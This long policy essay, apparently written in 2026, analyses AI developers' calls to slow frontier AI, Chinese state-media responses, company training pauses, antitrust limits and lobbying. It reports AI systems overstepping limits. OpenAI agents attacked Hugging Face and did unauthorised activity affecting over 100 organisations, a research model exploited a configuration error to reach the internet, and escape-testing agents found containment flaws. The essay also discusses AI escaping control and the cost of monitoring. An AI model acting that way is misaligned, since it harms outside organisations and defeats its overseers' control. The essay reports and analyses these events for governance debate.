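On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. (Alberto wrongly attributes the phrase to Xi Jinping.) HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展* summarises the commentary's argument that Amodei wanted first to widen the gap with China, by restricting its access to chips and American models, and only then to negotiate a joint slowdown with conditions.

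The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that the Global Times, a state newspaper, thought the calls' true purpose was to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony" in technology and exclude China from global AI governance. *China Daily*, another state newspaper, compared the American companies' coordination to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reported that *China Daily* said the companies aimed to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic.

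Chinese state media had already made similar complaints. In May Anthropic published a paper with two scenarios for 2028 and clearly preferred the one in which the United States leads China by 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed".

Amodei's own words support the newspapers' claim about the American lead. He wrote that his measures, if carried out well, would slow China down enough to widen it significantly. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want this. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Chinese open models are challenging the company on cost and performance. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes JPMorgan as putting some of this summer's releases close to the American frontier,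 and they were free to download and much cheaper to run.

The slowdown and the restrictions are different policies, though the state newspapers treat them as the same thing. A slowdown that China did not join would let it catch up, and only the restrictions on chips and copying would protect the American lead. The charge of seeking dominance therefore fits Amodei's export policy much better than the slowdown. It also fits OpenAI less well than Anthropic, since Lehane had suggested in May that China should belong to the proposed international body.

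The experts Qi interviewed answered that the Americans who wanted to slow down and the officials who refused were both trying to contain China. One expert, Ma Jihua, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" because each wants the others to do so while it keeps running. But OpenAI had already paused some of its training by then. The experts' theory is also hard to disprove, because it treats both calling for a slowdown and refusing one as signs of the same motive.

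Chinese state newspapers are not neutral judges either, because Chinese developers stand to gain if nobody restricts them. But Chinese institutions do not dismiss the danger. On 14 September, the day of the *China Daily* editorial, a Chinese standards body warned about recursive self-improvement and asked whether AI's development might outrun human control. *China Daily* itself had published an article in February saying it was "better to slow down a bit" for safety. By December, Thorbecke (2026) thought China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern, as she wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*. These statements suggest that Chinese objections are at least partly about who would set the terms, which an American negotiator could address.

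### Asking for cooperation while trying to win

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits a global slowdown would need China's cooperation while campaigning to hold China back. This objection applies even if Amodei sincerely wants China to join a slowdown, because his other demands may make China less likely to agree.

The game from the first section shows how that could happen. In the version where racing alone yields 2.5, each state prefers to slow down if the other does and to race if the other races. Let *q* be Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington will slow down. Slowing then yields China 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) on average, and racing yields 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Slowing is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. If American talk of winning lowers Beijing's estimate from 70 to 60 per cent, China's best choice changes from slowing to racing, even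 though the payoffs are the same.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar argument about real events. He found little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, and warned that Americans could help start that race by acting as though it were. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research he co-authored, describes how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin more bluntly called the belief that China would carry on if America slowed down "complete BS".

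The rhetoric appears to be reaching Chinese developers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely shared blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match his own work within a year, but thought that if he held back, other companies would build the same models anyway, so he said he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He added that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu speaks only for himself, but he gives almost the same reason for carrying on as the American companies do.

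*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) contains the most detailed criticism of Amodei's reasoning. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never shows how a lead in AI models would become military domination. A country can be ahead in models and behind in factories, energy or robotics, and its lead matters only if it can do something to its rival that the rival cannot counter. This affects pacing because Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. It is unclear how much slowing he would allow if nobody knows how to measure the lead.

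Bauschard also thinks Amodei changes his assumptions when he turns to China. Amodei warns elsewhere that AI could escape human control, but here he assumes a Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. If AI might escape, being first is much less valuable, because the winner might not control what it built. Amodei partly anticipates this objection, since he expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". But his main evidence for slowing down is an attack by agents from an American company, and he says similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

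An overwhelming American lead, which Amodei regards as room to slow down, could also be dangerous because it might give Beijing a reason to act quickly. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

Amodei hopes that a larger lead will make China more willing to negotiate. NATO set a precedent for combining pressure with an offer in 1979, when it decided to station new nuclear missiles in Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983 when the missiles began to arrive, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty followed four years later. A country that demands cooperation while building up its strength can therefore succeed.

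The comparison gives Amodei only limited support. NATO was ready to trade away its missiles, so for the comparison to hold, Washington would have to be equally ready to trade its chip controls for a verified slowdown. The treaty also came eight years after NATO's decision, far longer than Amodei thinks the world has. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* adds that his deadlines move. In January 2025 he expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's later paper places the decisive moment in 2028. If the time for America to widen its lead is always now, there may never be a good time to offer China a deal.

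### How the critics could be proved right

If the calls mainly put off restraint, the companies will stay vague about the conditions that would trigger it and name nobody to enforce them. They will also give up little before others act, and lobby against binding rules in their own countries.

OpenAI's November proposal has vague triggers and no enforcer. These gaps will be stronger evidence against the company if it still hasn't filled them after rivals or governments have asked it to. Giving something up in advance is harder to fake, and so far the companies have given up little compared with the seriousness of their warnings.

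Lobbying is the most informative test of the critics' charges. Critics who think a company wants delay should expect it to try to defeat or weaken a binding national law, while those who think it wants regulatory capture should expect it to support one that hurts competitors more. The same lobbying for the same bill therefore can't prove both charges. To show delay, a critic has to find the company opposing limits that would have changed its own plans, and to show capture, the critic has to identify a requirement that keeps competitors out without making anyone safer. If the Chinese newspapers are right, Anthropic will lobby hard for restrictions on China and lose interest in the limits on itself.

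## Whether a company has to wait for its rivals

An AI company's call for a treaty is a poor excuse for racing in the meantime if the company could withstand the effects of slowing down alone. But if slowing alone would ruin it, the call may be the most it can offer. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026, so there is now some evidence about which situation is more realistic.

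In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. He thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes, partly because he doubts that China would go on to push the frontier much further. According to The AI Daily Brief, some critics of the employees' letter in July thought, like David Sacks, that the industry could in theory stop the work on its own.

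The usual argument for waiting is that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind its rivals and, according to a report summarised by Fudan University, doesn't achieve its broader safety aims either. These claims are separate, because a pause might do nothing for safety even if the laboratory barely falls behind, and it might be well worth it even if the laboratory falls far behind.

### What the companies held back

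Developers build a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, which takes the most time and money, the model learns from a huge collection of data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The companies held back work at both stages in 2026 and also delayed some finished models.

| Company | What it held back | When | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
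| Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | February to June | Too dangerous for the public |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | It wanted better safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
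| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in the summer | To improve security and alignment |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained unauthorised internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, shelved in September | The model did not reliably stay within its instructions |
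| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November to January, at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment first |

A pause that a company chose before any accident is better evidence of its willingness to hold back than one that followed an accident. Pausing after an accident doesn't show that the company would have paused to prevent it.

OpenAI paused training in September after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company kept training stopped while it repaired its defences, and had teams of AI agents test them by trying to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days by the company's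 count, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported.

OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another escape could have brought lawsuits and embarrassment. A reckless company might still have carried on, but almost any other would stop for 11 days to fix a leak of this kind, whether or not it wanted the industry to slow down.

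The summer pauses are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes them to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. In responding to that evidence, the company acted on a test result before the model had harmed anyone. It paused its largest run for longer than the others while it checked how models behaved in smaller ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* dates the restart to 28 August, after the company had set stricter requirements for its training environment. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

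In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision also protected the company's business, since few customers want a model that ignores the limits they set.

Anthropic's November delay is the best example of a pause chosen in advance. Amodei said no particular incident or concern had caused it and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company has also fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. However, it continues smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledges will make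 up for some of the delay.

Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one advanced model to test it further and improve monitoring (UA.News, *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*). In August, Anthropic had disclosed a stronger model that it had no plans to release. An analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach AGI first if it didn't also pause internally while others held back (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Delaying internal use partly addresses that concern.

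People outside Anthropic can only partly check its claim to have delayed a model. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical piece by Tech Trenches, points out that the company never published the original November date and that it alone will decide when the security work is good enough. But Tech Trenches also found the delay in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale, which said the company had recently postponed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Because a false statement in the prospectus could bring legal penalties, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, though nobody outside can check by how much.

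### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that the September pause had "a real competitive cost". It gave no figure for either. The only number it published was for monitoring, which uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. On that estimate, a company that spends $1 billion running models under supervision pays another $200 million to supervise them. This cost continues for as long as the monitoring does, whereas a pause ends after a few weeks, and a less careful rival can spend the money on something else.

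Public rankings show no clear loss from OpenAI's summer pauses. When Astra came out in September, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall score as OpenAI's previous model, five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and behind a new model from Meta. But Willison lists other tests on which Astra did far better than its predecessor, especially in hacking and handling very long documents. Nobody has shown that two more weeks of reinforcement learning would have closed the five-point gap.

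In October Amodei wrote that holding back Mythos had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", in a post quoted by Tech Trenches. The company's revenue still grew quickly. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German guide for investors, puts it at $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Revenue therefore more than doubled in the second quarter, when Mythos was mostly still off general sale. It might have grown faster with Mythos on the market, but withholding the model did not cripple the company.

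November's delay cannot have reduced Anthropic's revenue yet, because a model due to start pretraining in November would not have been on sale by December. If the company loses customers because of the delay, it will lose them in 2027. It kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it then held back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

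Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, adding about $190 billion to the company's market value. The rise shows that investors did not regard a six-week wait as a disaster, but not that they rewarded restraint. The shares were joining a major stock index that day, which forced some funds to buy, and there were rumours of strong November sales. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus a month before.

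In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot, and Amodei decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, and it may be the most expensive case of holding back. It fits the usual argument against stopping alone, which is that the company loses a great deal and the industry does not slow down. Yet Anthropic, which then had about 50 employees, survived and became one of the leading developers.

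The effect of a delay depends on how fast the work is moving. In early November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If all progress stopped for six weeks of a year and continued at double speed for the other 46, the company would still make 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate. At the low end of METR's range, it would make about 60 weeks' worth. Anthropic could therefore take its six-week break and still make more progress than it did the year before.

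The same speed also means that a company gives up more progress by waiting. A six-week delay at the new rate loses as much progress as a 12-week delay at the old one, which helps explain why Amodei calls the delay substantial even though critics think it is small.

The evidence better supports the second part of the argument against stopping alone, that it does little for everyone else. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents, which puts it in direct competition with Anthropic, whose main customers include developers. Anthropic's delay had barely begun, so it didn't affect Google's timing, but the releases show that the frontier kept advancing while Anthropic waited.

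A company that pauses can remove the danger it creates itself, even if its rivals carry on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and OpenAI could secure its own research systems without anyone else's cooperation. But it could not, on its own, give governments and safety researchers more time before somebody builds a much more capable model. A company therefore has no reason to wait for its rivals before fixing its own safeguards, though waiting makes more sense when the aim is to slow the whole field.

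### How much of a lead six weeks uses up

Chinese developers are some months behind the American frontier. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, put the best open models about four months behind the best models of any kind. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this is a rough guide to how far Chinese developers trail. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put two Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Amodei's figure of six to twelve months is an upper limit, not an average.

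Leads over other frontier developers are much shorter. By Epoch's count, the lead in AI capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the typical leader kept it for about seven weeks.

| Margin | Length | Share that a six-week delay would use |
|---|---|---|
| Best open models behind the frontier (Epoch) | About 4 months | About 35% |
| Two Chinese open models, on cyber tasks (UK AI Security Institute) | 4 to 7 months | 20–35% |
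| Chinese models behind American ones, at most (Amodei) | 6 to 12 months | 12–23% |
| Typical time in first place (Epoch) | About 7 weeks | About 86% |

A leading American company that paused for six weeks would probably still be ahead of every Chinese developer when it resumed, but another American company might well have overtaken it.

Anthropic's waiting periods for new models fit that pattern. The 14 days it imposes on itself are well within the seven weeks that a leader typically stays ahead. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from Congress are longer than seven weeks but shorter than four months. A company that waited that long alone would risk losing its place, but if all American companies waited that long once, they would probably keep their lead over China.

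These figures have several limitations. The seven weeks measure how long a company stays in first place, not how far behind the next company is. A rival may be only days behind, or it may have been well behind until it released a much better model. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. Amodei's remark about Mythos implies that Anthropic once had a private lead of several months, and so could have waited for part of that time without losing it.

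Losing first place may not matter much, either. There are far fewer than 17 frontier developers, so some must have lost the lead and later regained it. If that happens regularly, using up 86 per cent of a typical period in the lead is an ordinary commercial risk. The risk would be much more serious if AI systems soon did most of the work of improving AI, because a small lead might then grow until nobody could catch up.

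The lead over foreign rivals is also uncertain because the lag of open models is weak evidence about Chinese models that only their developers can use. Chinese developers may depend partly on copying American models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants measures against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers without permission. To the extent that followers learn this way, they slow down when the leader releases less, so a pause uses up less of the lead than the table suggests.

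Suppose the American companies slow down together, and China neither joins them nor depends on copying their work. If they have a four-month lead, they can stop for four months before China catches up, or work at half speed for eight. Either option delays their progress by four months.

Amodei wants an extra year or two. A company acting alone can apparently manage weeks, and perhaps a few months if it has a large private lead. An agreement among American companies might extend this to between four months and a year. Beyond that, anyone who insists on staying ahead of China needs China to slow down too. The companies are therefore right that they need foreign cooperation to do everything they want, but they can do much more than they have so far without it.

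thezvi's view would allow them to go further. If China mostly catches up by following the leaders and would not push far beyond them, then drawing level is less dangerous than Amodei fears. Four months would then be a cautious limit.

### An agreement among American companies

If domestic rivals are the first obstacle, the most useful next step is an agreement with them, but American antitrust law may forbid it. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, although a company may generally decide on its own to produce less or delay a product.

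Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Court ruled that a group of competitors could not justify the rule by claiming that competition itself was bad for safety. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making a similar claim.

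On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of subscriptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They also want to represent other subscribers across the country.

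The plaintiffs' main evidence is what the companies' leaders said in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably to Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter that many senior employees signed. Huamani (2026) explains that they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down by itself.

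Google agreed in public that the industry should slow down, but its autumn releases suggest that it had not committed to doing so, and the plaintiffs' case looks weak as a result. The case would look much stronger if the companies did slow down together, since a court could then read the September statements as the start of an agreement. A company that wins this lawsuit because nobody slowed down still won't know whether a joint slowdown is legally safe.

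Amodei had expected this kind of trouble. In his September essay he asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By early October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

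The Justice Department had sounded more flexible in April, when Omeed Assefi, the acting head of its antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions", though he also promised to crack down on unlawful collaboration (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). But a promise by the department not to sue does not bind private plaintiffs, who can recover three times their losses if they win, so the companies need an act of Congress for reliable protection.

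Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. He is right about some of the work, because each company can admit evaluators, publish its test results and delay its own models without an agreement with its rivals. Companies can often write common safety standards too, because courts weigh the benefits of such standards against any harm to competition. They can also jointly ask Congress for a law that restrains them all. The Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to government from antitrust claims since 1961.

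Joint limits on computing power, capability or release dates are much riskier under antitrust law, because they look most like a cartel's limits on output. They are also the measures that would slow frontier AI development most. Antitrust law therefore gives the companies a real excuse for not agreeing on a common pace, but not for failing to take the other steps.

AI companies have cooperated when their commercial interests were at stake. Semafor cites an April Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models. The comparison isn't exact, because sharing information about theft restricts competition much less than a joint limit on training would. But their cooperation suggests the companies can get past legal worries when they want something enough.

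Companies could also slow down together without a deal. American law does not normally forbid a company from independently choosing to copy a rival. One developer could adopt a short wait, such as 14 days, and extend it if others followed, much as Schelling's donors take turns making small payments. The companies' lawyers would worry about public invitations to join in, which a court might read as an offer. But a rival that matched the wait for its own safety reasons would face fairly little legal risk.

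For this to work, each company must be able to see what the others are doing. Embedded evaluators could confirm a wait without passing on trade secrets, but thezvi reports that the developers are not giving them all the access that "employee-like" implies, partly to protect intellectual property. Anthropic's 14-day rule gives its rivals something to match. In a statement a few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI offered a published measure of its progress but no waiting period.

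## What the companies have lobbied for

Most proposals for international oversight depend partly on national law, so a company that wants a joint slowdown can lobby for many useful measures at home. A law requiring outside audits of every frontier developer would help OpenAI find out whether its rivals work to comparable standards, and would provide part of the verification that Anthropic's offer to slow down depends on. Each company can therefore work towards its own condition through US federal, Californian or EU law without waiting for China to act.

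### The record up to 2025

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured creating a new agency to grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. The following month *TIME* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In 2022 the company had urged European officials not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk", which would have imposed strict duties on testing and human oversight. The text the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not classify such systems as high risk, but it gave their developers some lighter duties.

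These positions can be partly reconciled. OpenAI lobbied the Europeans before Altman spoke to the senators, and about models far weaker than the ones he wanted to license. But in the same month that he asked the senators for a strict new regulator, Altman also said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, which would soon become law. He withdrew the threat within days.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and answer in court if their carelessness led to a catastrophe. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules belonged at the federal level and that the bill might drive companies out of the state. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Musk supported it.

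Anthropic took a middle position. It first asked legislators to change the bill, partly to restrict the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that nobody in 2024 could yet say which safety requirements would matter. Anthropic had found with its own voluntary policy that trivial requirements could take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort. This is a good argument against writing detailed rules too early, but a weaker one for limiting the state's power to act before a disaster, which is the kind of power he now wants governments to have.

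In 2024 OpenAI told California to leave AI safety rules to the federal government. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. If both governments had done as OpenAI asked, no binding state or federal safety rule would have applied to it.

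Anthropic, by contrast, lobbied members of Congress that year to vote against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, according to Albergotti (2025) in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*. Annoyed White House officials complained about the lobbying in a meeting. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish their safety practices. Without the law, Anthropic argued, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. Anthropic was backing a small remedy for this competitive pressure within the US, and doing so strained its relations with the administration somewhat.

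### OpenAI changes course

OpenAI's position shifted in 2026. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, which the company published on 3 June, proposed a federal framework built on the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois had passed. It also proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models.

In his September post asking Congress for mandatory rules, Lehane also endorsed four California bills. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would register AI auditors and require them to be independent. The other two covered children's use of chatbots and screening synthetic DNA orders. He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He also wanted states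 to keep passing laws until Congress acted. In June, the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) had still described OpenAI as wanting regulation only at the federal level.

All four bills had passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed them, so its support could influence only the governor's decision to sign. SB 813 and AB 1405 would help build a profession of outside assessors, which OpenAI needs if it wants to compare itself with rivals, but neither would by itself delay a model. Lehane's request for an incident-reporting law is more demanding, because it would require companies to notify any organisation whose systems their models had broken into during testing. OpenAI itself would have had to do this over the summer.

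The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require frontier developers to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill also contains an emergency power to shut down a model. In September, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed a plan for mandatory outside reviews, apparently this bill.

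A law with a shutdown power could stop something OpenAI wanted to do, so this endorsement is better evidence of sincerity than the California ones. It isn't conclusive, because the original bill would also have barred states from imposing new risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers, and OpenAI had been asking for relief from state laws since 2025. By November Trahan was proposing to let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If OpenAI supports the bill in that form, it will be harder to argue that the company only wanted to avoid state regulation.

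OpenAI objected to the strict AI provisions of a Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supported, and suggested a requirement closer to the one in Illinois (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). But Lehane listed independent audits under the Massachusetts legislation among the measures OpenAI had supported, so the disagreement may have been about the details.

### The money behind the candidates

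Some of the largest sums have come from people connected to OpenAI rather than from the company. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that can raise and spend without limit, started in August 2025 to support candidates who want a single national approach to AI with light regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. The Los Angeles Times reported that another $100 million had ties to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. It also said that OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group, although the company says it is independent.

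Anthropic has given to the other side, funding Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported on 30 September that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the associated network. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's gift on elections. The gift can still help candidates indirectly, because it pays for other work and leaves more of the other donors' money for campaigns.

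The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores had written the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, as a member of New York's state assembly. A committee funded mostly by Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and he lost in June. Three months later, Lehane listed the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI had supported.

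Brockman's donation is hard to reconcile with his public proposals. He co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 call for an international authority and its November 2026 call for limits on superintelligence. In between, he helped fund a campaign network that attacked a politician who wrote one of the few American laws on frontier safety. One national law would be easier to fit into a treaty than fifty state laws, and Brockman could defend the donation on that ground. But no such national law exists yet, and until one does, defeating state legislators leaves fewer rules to build on and warns other politicians against proposing them.

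The strategy may be becoming less effective. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October and still had tens of millions in the bank. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Still, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups linked to the industry.

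### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's principles

In his June essay, Amodei favours an aviation-style regulator that could act against a model if outside tests found unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could bring on the other dangers sooner. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state laws unless it passed a rigorous federal law.

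On 16 October Politico revealed that Anthropic had been giving congressional offices a draft bill. It was weaker than the June framework in several ways. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger had to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt one on its own. Developers could pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, audits and the reporting of critical incidents.

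The most telling change is that automated research was no longer a ground for blocking a model, a month after Amodei had named AI's growing role in building its successors as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said some ideas in the September pacing essay were too new to put into legislative language (thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). But automated research was already in the June framework, so newness does not explain its absence.

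Cimino had better answers on other points. He said the draft took its damage threshold from California law, though he accepted that the threshold probably needed another look. The draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release, and would require developers to report when a model escaped containment and got into outside systems. Cimino also promised to make clearer what states could still do. Anthropic also had reason to fear giving one official the power to shut it down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

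Distrust of the administration is a good reason to involve a judge, but a weaker reason to make the Commerce Department prove an imminent catastrophe, because a court could guard against political abuse while applying a lower standard. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, officials might have wanted to halt OpenAI's agents but been unable to show that deaths or a billion dollars of damage were imminent.

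Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI first called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic for proposing a bill at all. He thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act's provisions for auditors' access to information but had weaker emergency and rulemaking powers. thezvi argued that a safety-minded company should not have offered less than a compromise already before Congress. That objection is sound. Anthropic's draft would have given the public and the government more information about frontier developers than having no law, but legislators were choosing between several bills, and a weak draft from the company best known for supporting regulation could make a stronger one look extreme.

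On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for a law covering frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe them:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
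2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or licensed outside firms would test models, and regulators could block their release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, under a system modelled on the supervision of banks.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** This is the wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build the next one. An agency could extend it.
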